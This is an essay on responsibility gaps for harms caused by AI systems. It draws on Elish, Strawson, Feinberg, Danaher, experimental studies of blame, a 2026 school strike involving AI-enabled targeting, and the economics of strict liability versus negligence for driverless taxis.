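Many people who work with automated systems have much less choice than a taxi company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operators of complex systems often take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent, which protects the system and the people who built it. She calls these operators "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

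One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, after which much of the blame fell on the control room operators. They had misunderstood what was happening in the reactor, partly because a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash in Arizona, is a harder case because she was partly at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Vasquez could have done better, but she hadn't designed a job that consisted of watching a computer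 drive for hours. It can be unfair to put nearly all the blame on someone who deserves only some of it.

A *misfired imputation* is a different kind of unfairness, in which an institution assigns responsibility to someone for reasons she could not assess or contest. The British Post Office did this on a large scale. In 1999 it began to introduce a computer system called Horizon to keep the accounts of its branches, many of which sub-postmasters ran under contract. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office made sub-postmasters pay the difference out of their own pockets, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. The sub-postmasters couldn't inspect the software. The courts in England and Wales made it harder for them by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence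 that it wasn't. (The EU's new product liability rules do nearly the opposite when a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.)

The sub-postmasters had signed contracts that made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, so signing a contract doesn't always make even a debt fair. The taxi company can read its own logs, hire experts and argue in court that its car never touched the pedestrian, whereas a sub-postmaster had only the figures on her screen. A rule like Rule 1 is therefore much easier to defend when the bearer is an organisation that can check the facts than when it is an employee or a small contractor who can't.

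### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. American forces were using an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven in the war, and many people immediately blamed AI for the strike.

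American officials were slow to accept that the missiles were American. On 7 March, President Trump said without evidence that the attack was "done by Iran", ProPublica reported. In May, the head of US Central Command, Brad Cooper, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November,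 according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission thought American forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that they had hit it by accident while attacking the military site next door. The forces could still have mistaken the school for something else and not known that children were inside. But the investigators did say that American forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

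*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg the mistake resulted from flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note saying one of its targets was a school.

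On this evidence, Minab is probably not a responsibility gap of the kind that worried Sparrow. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that people were at fault, whereas later accounts mention AI. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because it is people who rely too much on a system. People also let the imagery go out of date, cut the staff, and approved the target. Checks on targets exist largely to prevent the killing of civilians, so some of these people may well satisfy both the control and epistemic conditions.

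Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with two earlier American ones in Afghanistan. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The second, in 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The United States was describing such deaths as misfortunes before there was an AI to blame, calling the first strike a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake".

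AI may still have made the mistake more likely. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such systems can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. According to White House figures cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, roughly one every four minutes. If an officer had very little time to check the school, she may be closer to Elish's crumple zone than to a culprit. The blame would then move up to whoever set that pace, unless they also had an excuse.

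The public does not know who, if anyone, was at fault. This is an epistemic gap in Veluwenkamp's sense, and it is partly deliberate, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. A blank cheque signed by a general would not have helped much. Anyone who was reckless deserves blame with or without it, and if nobody was reckless, signing it would not make the general blameworthy.

The responsible state is easier to identify. Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. This is what Kelsen called central imputation, and it doesn't depend on what Maven did. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would also name the state, as the user of the system.

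Kiener's conditions could make many more people answerable, including analysts, commanders, the officials who cut the staff and perhaps the suppliers. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. A supplier can't explain much to the parents if it doesn't know what its product did, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

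The American government could explain more. Shalev reports that UN investigators wrote to it three times and got no reply. The government could accept a duty to answer the families now, without first deciding who was to blame.

The Pentagon's report could still show that analysts made every check a careful analyst would make, and that Maven misidentified the school in a way nobody could have detected. Minab would then be much closer to Sparrow's case, but the old imagery and the missed note suggest that this is not what happened.

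## What is lost if the person held responsible deserves no blame?

A rule that makes the taxi company pay can be fair to the company and still leave the pedestrian with a grievance. She has her money and an account of the accident, but nobody to be angry with. People who hold someone responsible for an injury usually want more than a payment. They resent that person, expect them to feel guilty and apologise, and sometimes want a court to punish them. These responses seem to make sense only towards someone who did wrong. If so, the party a rule holds responsible may not be a fitting target for them, and the council has closed only part of the responsibility gap.

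### Resentment and excuses

P. F. Strawson introduced the phrase "reactive attitudes" in his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Resentment is a response to how someone treats us, indignation to how someone treats other people, and guilt to how we have treated others. Each depends more on the good or ill will behind the conduct than on the harm. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will normally resent only the second person.

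Strawson describes two ways we can stop resenting someone who has injured us. If we learn that the person didn't know what they were doing or couldn't help it, we stop resenting them for that injury, but we still see them as someone we could resent for another. If we learn that the person is a small child or seriously deranged, we tend to drop resentment altogether and think about how to manage, treat or train them. Strawson calls this the objective attitude.

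The engineers at the taxi company have an ordinary excuse, because nothing they did showed disregard for the pedestrian, and Rule 1 doesn't change that. The objective attitude is the appropriate one to take toward the car, and the engineers will retrain it. Strawson doubted that people could give up the reactive attitudes even if a theory such as determinism convinced them that they should, and a by-law about taxis is unlikely to redirect those attitudes.

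The rule can, however, make resentment fitting later, though only if somebody breaks a duty that the rule created. Once the company owes her money, for example, it wrongs her if it ignores her letters or drags out the claim for two years in the hope that she will settle for less.

### Punishments and penalties

In "The Expressive Function of Punishment" (1965), Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments from mere penalties. Parking tickets and free kicks in football are penalties, which an authority imposes for breaking a rule but which carry no condemnation. A prison sentence is a punishment because, by convention, it also expresses the community's resentment and disapproval. Feinberg thought this explained why people object much more strongly to strict liability when the sentence is imprisonment than when it is a fine, since the prisoner not only loses his freedom but is also condemned without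 deserving it.

He also pointed out that condemnation is useful. If a pilot shoots down a foreign aircraft without orders, his government can disavow the act by punishing him. A conviction can also show that the state takes its own law seriously and clear other people of suspicion.

Suppose the council tried to get some of these benefits by adding to Rule 1 a large fine for every injury, whether or not anyone was careless. If the public knows that the company did nothing wrong, people will come to see the fine as a licence fee charged at irregular intervals. If the public doesn't know, the fine will condemn the company, but only because people falsely believe it did something wrong. Either way, the council doesn't get a condemnation that is both real and deserved.

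### Wootton's proposal to convict without guilt

People argued about responsibility without blame in criminal law long before the law had to deal with learning machines. Around 1960, Barbara Wootton, an English social scientist and magistrate, proposed that to convict a defendant, a court should have to establish only that they had done the prohibited thing. Whether the defendant had meant to do it, had been careless or was mentally ill would matter afterwards, when officials chose the measure most likely to prevent a repeat.

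The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (1975), in *On Guilt, Responsibility and Punishment*, sets out Wootton's reasons before attacking them. Courts excuse some offenders because a mental disorder left them unable to resist an impulse. Wootton's main argument is that no science can tell a person who could not resist from one who did not, because nobody can experience another person's impulses. She also examined 25 definitions of mental health and found that they relied on values. "Adaptation", for example, may mean one thing in a competitive society and another on a South Sea island. Sometimes the only evidence of the illness is the behaviour it is supposed to excuse. A well-off woman who steals things she has no use for may seem ill because her thefts make no sense, but this doesn't show that her impulse was harder to resist than a poor man's hunger.

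Ross objects that Wootton demands a kind of knowledge on which no moral or legal code could be founded. He also says she commits an obvious non sequitur by discarding intention and negligence along with mental illness. Her argument does seem to have a gap, because even if nobody can tell whether a thief could have resisted stealing, a court can often tell whether a driver aimed at a pedestrian or skidded on ice.

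Wootton also argues that if the criminal law exists to prevent harm, guilt is irrelevant, because the victim is just as dead whatever the killer intended. Ross thinks this argument rests on a confusion. In his view, disapproval is itself a way of guiding behaviour, in morality as much as in law, and the conditions of guilt are adapted to that purpose. H. L. A. Hart worried, more practically, that under Wootton's scheme even an obviously accidental blow could lead to official proceedings, so people could no longer keep the state out of their lives by choosing to obey the law.

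Ross noticed that reformers like Wootton wanted to abolish disapproval of offenders but not their suffering. The authorities could still lock an offender up, perhaps indefinitely, and call it treatment. Guilt had at least limited punishment, which had to be in proportion to it. Ross feared that without that limit, the state's power over the individual would have no bounds.

This danger is much smaller for compensation. Under Rule 1, the company owes no more than the pedestrian's medical bills and lost wages, which a court can add up without asking whether anyone is guilty. Punishment without guilt has no such measure, because nobody can say how many months in prison should follow a blameless swerve.

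Ross is especially useful here because he did not believe that responsibility is a hidden fact about people. He had studied with Kelsen, and he classed "responsible" with "tû-tû", a word he had invented for an imaginary tribe in an earlier essay. In that tribe, anyone who eats the chief's food is tû-tû, and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification. The word refers to nothing and merely connects the meal with the ceremony. Ross thus agreed with defenders of the imputation reply that norms connect what someone did with what may happen to her, but he still thought that punishment should depend on guilt.

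### The retribution gap

In 2016, Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argued that robots would leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserved it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an agent causes a harm, people want to blame and punish that agent or whoever is responsible for it, and many philosophers think they are right to do so.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
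3. So people will want to blame and punish the robots or those who made them.
4. But neither will be fitting targets.
5. If people want to punish someone and there is no fitting target, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will produce retribution gaps.

Danaher supports the psychological part of premise 1 with evidence that people readily see agency in things that move, will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off, and base the punishment more on the wrong done than on what would deter others. Premise 4 is a claim about what usually happens, and he allows for exceptions. It also relies on a demanding standard, since he thinks retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A programmer guilty of ordinary carelessness might owe damages and deserve some criticism, but she is not a fitting target for retribution by this standard.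 So there may be a retribution gap even when somebody is at fault. Large development teams can widen this gap, since each member may have contributed only a little.

Danaher accepts the objection that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so a believer in retribution has nothing to complain about. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment they may rightly impose, and he worries about its consequences. People may find scapegoats, or they may lose faith in courts that never convict anyone and take the law into their own hands. But the public may also become more willing to listen to opponents of retributive punishment.

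Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are much easier to close, and suggests strict liability, vicarious liability and insurance funds. He also considers punishing a company's senior managers for what its robots do, as commanders are punished for what their troops do. If managers knew of this rule in advance, they would be more cautious and have less reason to complain. But he recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita allegedly didn't know what his troops were doing. A strict rule of command may lead to the punishment of people who don't deserve it, while a looser one may again leave nobody to punish.

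He also notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, fining the banks did not satisfy the public, who wanted individual bankers punished. But many people believed that particular bankers had behaved disgracefully, so the example doesn't show whether naming a company as the bearer would satisfy the public if everyone in the company had been careful.

### Whom do people blame?

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of Danaher's argument. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after checks on attention, speed and native language. Each participant read one version of Sparrow's story, in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants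 then rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

Readers thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But the AI's average rating for moral responsibility was still above the midpoint of the scale, except in Japan, where it was not clearly different from the midpoint. Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea of a morally responsible machine. Readers held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations in the 2023 draft of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. Ratings for the pilot (human or AI) and the general taken together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

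Kneer and Christen see this as support for the retribution gap, because if ordinary people thought as Matthias and Sparrow do, they would hardly have held the general and his AI responsible. But none of the five questions concerned punishment, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone wanted retribution. The researchers also didn't ask whether the general had been careless. Some readers may have thought it reckless to send such a system into battle. If so, they were blaming him for a fault, as most theories say they should. Kneer and Christen also concede in the draft that the evidence for innate retributivism is mixed, and that many psychologists see punishment as a way of keeping people cooperative.

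An earlier experiment, reported in Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), bears on the epistemic condition. In it, 513 Americans read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether a dry season made people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Jarvis's knowledge had the largest effect on how wrong people thought the action was. The outcome had only a small effect, and whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no significant difference. A legislature can write a rule that assigns responsibility regardless of knowledge, but the people in this experiment still considered knowledge in their moral judgement, even when Jarvis was a company.

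*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) gives a different picture of what people want from an AI system. It reports two experiments, each with about 200 Americans, that used real bail cases from Florida. An AI program or a human judge gave advice on bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants rated eight kinds of responsibility. They gave the humans more responsibility for the task itself, but they blamed humans and AI to a similar degree and thought them similarly liable. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all, so this similarity is less dramatic than it sounds. Participants gave the highest rating to answerability. They thought that whoever made the decision should justify it, and they expected this as much of an AI as of a human.

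*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, reports three studies with 1,153 participants on cases in which an AI system did clearer harm. The system either rejected Taylor's job application or decided that Taylor was not an urgent case at a hospital. In some versions it gave Taylor's sex or race as its reason. In the hospital stories, Taylor either received medication or died while waiting. A discriminatory reason mostly increased blame for the system's developer. Taylor's death mostly increased blame for the hospital, although the hospital had done the same thing in the versions where she survived.

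How much participants blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought that blaming a machine made sense. The reasons they gave accounted for most of the variation that the statistical model could explain. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one category of reasons included statements that the system was to blame, which is nearly the same judgement. Participants who blamed the machine blamed the developer no less, and if anything slightly more, so people do not have a fixed amount of blame to divide up.

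### Does blame follow the rule?

If people start to blame whoever a rule names, the council might close the retribution gap after all, though perhaps unjustly. The researchers in these four sets of experiments didn't test this. They varied the agent, the harm, the knowledge and the explanation, but they didn't compare how people assign blame with and without being told that a law makes a particular party liable. Researchers could easily run this test with the taxi story, provided they first told readers that nobody at the company had been careless.

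The indirect evidence is mixed. The general in Kneer and Christen's story drew more blame when he sent an AI, even without any new rule, so people do place more blame further up the chain of command when a machine does the harm. But people still judged him less responsible than a human pilot would have been. Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) that did measure punishment and found that people in charge can escape more of it by delegating to a machine than to a human. Lima and colleagues warn that rules making one party liable may clash with the public's habit of blaming several, and suggest joint liability for developers and users as a starting point.

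After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, a different company. Some of the attackers may have been worried about their own safety or their jobs, so retribution may not have been their only motive. But if they were partly seeking it, they took their anger out on vans that had no part in the crash, and it seems doubtful that a clause in a liability statute would have redirected that anger.

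### Is a missing culprit a loss?

In "Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?" (2022), Peter Königs questions whether any of this should worry us. He argues that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when the gaps arise or why they would be bad, and he tries to answer both the fear of harmful consequences and Sparrow's argument from the ethics of war. The pedestrian might add that if she had broken her leg on an icy pavement that the council had gritted properly, she would have had nobody to resent, and it would be odd to say that she had been deprived of a culprit.

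Marc Champagne, who proposed the blank cheque with Ryan Tonkens, thinks the gap does need filling. In "A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm" (2023), the two extend their proposal from weapons to all robots. Someone who activates a robot would make herself answerable in advance for whatever it does. This is more attractive than the original plan, which included punishment, because it emphasizes answerability. It is a good answer to Königs if he is claiming that nobody needs to step forward after an accident. But he may be claiming that no blame is missing when an accident has no culprit. I think that claim is right, and the proposal doesn't answer it.

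Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, goes further and questions the value of blame itself. Gogoshin argues that the practice is flawed and that AI does not threaten the goods we ought to care about. Lima and colleagues' experiments illustrate the first claim. Participants blamed the hospital more when the patient happened to die, which is hard to defend if blame should depend on conduct. A community that can protect people and look after victims in other ways may not need to preserve every habit of blame.

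Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, is similarly suspicious of the wish for retribution. He argues that the intuitions behind it cannot justify punishing anyone when a robot does harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. Danaher would agree, and so would any retributivist, since retributivism forbids punishing people who don't deserve it. More usefully, Kraaijeveld suggests that people should take responsibility for these intuitions, as some philosophers think they should for their implicit biases. The pedestrian can decide not to act on her wish for someone to suffer for her broken leg, even though she can't help having it.

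Kneer and Christen point out that if people adapt to harms without culprits, they may stop wanting to punish bad conduct where somebody really is at fault. If a taxi company pays every claim promptly, people might not ask whether its engineers ignored a warning. After a strike like the one in Minab, a public that had learned not to look for culprits would more readily accept an official's explanation that the system made a tragic error. This seems to me a more serious loss than an unsatisfied wish for revenge, because it affects victims of real wrongs.

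Danaher himself later argued that some gaps are worth having. "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022) considers choices in which every option sacrifices something important. Suppose two patients need the only free ventilator. A doctor who chooses between them may be troubled by the decision for the rest of her life, even if she chose as well as anyone could. A machine could spare her this by making the choice, but only if people do not then insist on finding a human being to blame. The idea is humane, but it needs safeguards, because a minister who had cut the budget for ventilators could also use the machine to escape blame. It doesn't apply to the taxi, whose swerve was not a tragic choice, but it does suggest that having no one to blame can sometimes be a relief to everyone.

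### Could people blame the machine instead?

Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges argue in "The Point of Blaming AI Systems" (2024) that blaming an AI system can make good sense because it can serve many of the same functions as blaming humans. They treat this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to extend the practice to AI. For example, a lawyer who tells a language model that it was wrong to invent a court ruling may get better answers for the rest of the conversation, and the trainee beside her learns that inventing rulings is unacceptable. An essay in The Gradient recommends that engineers build military robots that respond to criticism and blame. Its author expects that such robots could one day be blameworthy without feeling pain, which Sparrow would deny.

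However, a response can be useful without being fitting. Shouting at a dog may stop it from stealing sausages, but the dog is not guilty of theft. Danaher makes the point with a scene from *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty beats his broken-down car with a branch. If satisfying the wish to punish were all that mattered, beating the car would close the gap.

Makers could also exploit people's tendency to blame machines. Danaher cites experiments in which people blamed a robot more if it was more autonomous or looked more human, and less if it explained what it was doing. A taxi company could give its cars names and friendly faces so that angry passengers blame the car instead of the company. Lima and colleagues' finding about developers eases this worry somewhat, but the experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl makes it reasonable.

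### What the company can give the pedestrian

Da Silva notes that a responsibility gap can make it hard for victims to get compensation, or even an apology or an explanation. A rule can help much more with some of these than with others.

Compensation does not require fault. The pedestrian owes the same rent whether the engineers were careful or reckless, and the company's money can pay it in either case.

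To get an explanation, she needs someone who has the logs, understands them and has a duty to tell her what they contain. A rule can create that duty, or somebody at the company can take it on voluntarily, as Kiener proposes. The bail experiments suggest that an explanation may matter to people more than blame does. It may still disappoint her, because nobody can tell her what the swerve was for.

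An apology is harder, because the company cannot honestly say that it wronged her, and she has nothing to forgive. It can still tell her, in person if need be, that it is sorry she is hurt, that she did nothing to cause it, and that it has withdrawn the version of the software that swerved. If the council's rule required companies to admit wrongdoing after every accident, the admissions would soon be worthless, even from companies that had done something wrong.

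Guilt is also lost, though something close to it may remain. Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own. An engineer who trained the taxi's software might feel some of it, because her work contributed to the injury. The company's insurer would have no reason to feel it, though a rule could just as easily make the insurer the responsible party.

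Condemnation requires a real wrong, but a community can get some of the benefits Feinberg listed by other means. The city can disavow the swerve by suspending the service until the fault is fixed, and an inquiry can clear the engineers of suspicion by finding that they were careful. But if the inquiry finds that a manager knew of the fault and kept the cars running, the pedestrian has been wronged, even if they are compensated under Rule 1.

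So it matters that payment doesn't end the inquiry. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without regard to fault since 1974, and in return bars most lawsuits for damages over them. A patient injured by treatment may therefore never get to question the doctor in court. But since the 1990s, a separate Health and Disability Commissioner has been able to investigate complaints about care and say publicly that a doctor fell short. A city that adopts Rule 1 could do the same for its taxis, with one office to pay the pedestrian and another to find out whether anyone deserves her anger.

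## Do imputation rules still give people reasons to prevent harm?

Under Rule 1, the taxi company pays for every injury its cars cause, however careful it was. It still has a reason to be careful, because a careful company injures fewer people and so pays less often. On the standard economic view, this is reason enough if the company can afford to pay, and Rule 1 even encourages some precautions that a rule against carelessness does not.

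### Why a blameless company still takes care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard analysis. Suppose that someone whose activity may injure others spends x on care. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm worth h. The expected cost of care and accidents together is

> x + p(x)h

The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. It usually doesn't prevent every accident, because at some point a further precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent.

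Under strict liability, the injurer pays for her precautions and for any harm, so self-interest leads her to the best level of care, the one that minimizes the total expected cost of both. Under a negligence rule, she pays for harm only if she took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, she will take it, because taking less care would expose her to liability for the whole harm and taking more would gain her nothing. With perfectly informed courts, then, both rules produce the same level of care, but they differ in who bears the cost of the accidents that still happen.

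Suppose a firm develops software for driverless cars, and there is a 10% chance that a fault will cause 1,000,000 euros of harm this year. For 40,000 euros, the firm can run extra tests that cut the chance to 5%. If the firm has to pay for any harm, the tests cut its expected damages by 50,000 euros, so it runs them. Nobody has to show that the firm would have been to blame for skipping them.

Suppose instead that a user is responsible under the rule. She owns the car but can't run the tests because she has no access to the software. The rule costs her 100,000 in expectation, and she can reduce that cost only by giving up the car.

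### What a court cannot see

Under a negligence rule, courts must work out how much care was best and then find out how much the injurer took. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks her mirror, which nobody can establish after a crash. A driver who is liable only for proven carelessness has little legal reason to check it more often. Strict liability gives her a reason to take every precaution that is worth the effort or expense, whether or not a court could find out about it.

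Firms face the same choice. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) imagines a construction firm with an old crane, which it may replace with a safer one under strict liability because it will have to pay for any accident. Under negligence, the firm may keep the old crane because it knows a victim would struggle to prove that the crane clearly needed replacing.

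Software development has many cases like that of the old crane. The extra testing might mean having an engineer spend months checking recordings of uneventful drives for anything odd. If no court would call a firm careless for skipping this work, doing it would not reduce the developer's liability under a negligence rule. The developer may also control the evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) mostly favours an inquiry into how the person and the system planned the task together, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when records of their interaction are unavailable. It adds that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Under a negligence rule, a company could benefit from keeping poor records.

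Negligence also ignores how much of an activity people engage in, a point that goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Even after the tests, there is a 5% chance of harm, or an expected harm of 50,000. Suppose releasing the software would earn the developer 70,000 before it pays for tests or damages. Under negligence, it pays 40,000 for the tests, owes no damages, and makes 30,000. But the full cost of the release, including the expected harm, is 90,000, so the release does more harm than good if nobody else benefits. Under strict liability, the developer bears that full cost, so it cancels the release. Strict liability similarly affects how many cars a taxi company runs and, through fares, how many rides people take.

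Strict liability, by contrast, gives victims less reason to limit their own risky activity. A pedestrian who expects full compensation has less financial reason to avoid busy streets, so negligence is the better rule where limiting victims' activity matters more than limiting injurers'. Negligence probably isn't the better rule for taxis, since few pedestrians would risk a broken leg just because someone else would pay for it.

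American courts generally impose strict liability for a dangerous activity only if it is also uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell found no other country with this second requirement and thinks it a mistake, because common dangers, such as drivers hitting pedestrians, injure the most people. If courts applied the requirement to driverless taxis, the companies might face strict liability while only a few of the taxis were on the road, but not once there were thousands.

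### A developer with too little to lose

This assumes the developer can pay the damages. A developer with assets of 200,000 can't lose more than that, so halving a 10% risk reduces its expected loss by only 10,000, and it won't spend 40,000 on the tests. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The table compares strict liability with a negligence rule under which a court would require the tests.

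| Developer's assets | Rule | Expected cost without the tests | Expected cost with the tests | Runs them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 or more | Strict liability | 100,000 | 90,000 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 or more | Negligence | 100,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
| 600,000 | Strict liability | 60,000 | 70,000 | No |
| 600,000 | Negligence | 60,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
| 200,000 | Strict liability | 20,000 | 50,000 | No |
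| 200,000 | Negligence | 20,000 | 40,000 | No |

(The figures ignore the fact that a developer who has spent 40,000 on tests has that much less to lose. Including it would change them slightly but none of the answers.)

Negligence has an advantage in the middle rows. Under strict liability, the tests only lower the developer's chance of paying, so they are worth running only if the developer has assets of at least 800,000. Under negligence, running the tests removes the liability altogether, so assets of 400,000 are enough. A city that wants small firms to take an easily checked precaution may do better to require it than to rely on Rule 1.

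More generally, a bearer takes a precaution out of self-interest if its cost is less than

> (the chance of having to pay if harm occurs) × (the fall in the probability of harm) × (the harm or the bearer's assets, whichever is smaller)

If any of these factors is zero, the rule prevents nothing. The bearer must be able to affect the risk, know that the rule applies to it, and have enough to lose. The first factor also depends on whether victims can trace the harm. A rich developer that expects to pay in only three cases out of four would save only 37,500 by testing, so it skips the tests. Shavell proposes raising damages in the cases that reach court. Here, damages of about 1,333,000 would bring the expected saving back to 50,000. This matters for harms that are hard to trace, like the false tip in Philadelphia, which the police might never have connected with Anthropic if the company hadn't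 found it in its own logs.

Sharing liability can cause the same problem. Suppose two firms could each run the tests, and each must pay half the damages. Either firm would save only 25,000 by running the tests, which cost 40,000, so neither does. They could split the cost, since each would then pay 20,000 to save 25,000, but they would have to cooperate before anything had gone wrong. Dividing damages by Shapley shares may therefore be fair to those who pay and still give each of them too little reason to prevent future harm.

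### Who can prevent the harm?

If both sides have taken the care the law requires, somebody still has to bear the remaining loss. Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, would assign it to the party whose actions affect the expected loss more and whose precautions are harder to verify in court. For a fault in driving software, that is usually the developer, who chooses the training data and the tests.

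The taxi company, as deployer, may be unable to change the software, but it decides where the cars run and who it buys them from. It also knows the law and usually has something to lose. Making it liable can influence the developer indirectly, because a company that pays for accidents will pay more for safer software.

This indirect pressure may be too weak. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The firms bear the cost of accidents and bargain with the provider over its fee. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture everything that others gain from a safer model. In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable too and finds a similar result, probably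 because a provider that takes on liability can charge more for access. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and because it is theoretical, it doesn't show how much real providers underinvest.

Users are poorly placed to bear liability for most software faults, but the owner of a driverless car can install updates and report strange behaviour. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) suggests allowing partial liability, under which someone might have a duty to report a problem but not to solve it. This suits users much better than liability for the whole accident, because they can report problems.

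Juries may shift the burden to users anyway. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and data loss, and to divide the fault between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36% assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation.

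Shifting fault away from the developer affects prevention as well as fairness. Suppose a jury assigns 30% of the fault to a user, and the developer pays only its own share. The tests then save the developer 35,000, which is less than they cost. In the few American states where a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing, blaming the victim could remove the developer's liability completely. Rule 1 avoids this by settling in advance who bears responsibility, as long as the company can't use a pedestrian's small mistakes as a defense.

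The machine is the worst party to hold liable, at least for now. It might be able to respond to liability, which was the first purpose Hage gave for imposing it, but it normally owns nothing. If the law made the car alone liable, neither the developer nor anyone else would save money by running the tests.

### Can insurers make developers careful?

An insurer can charge less to firms that take precautions. Suppose it can check whether the developer ran the tests. Before adding its own costs, it will charge about 100,000 for full cover without the tests and 50,000 with them, so even a fully insured developer saves 50,000 in premiums by running them. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge the same either way, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to run the tests. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers usually respond by making the customer bear part of each loss.

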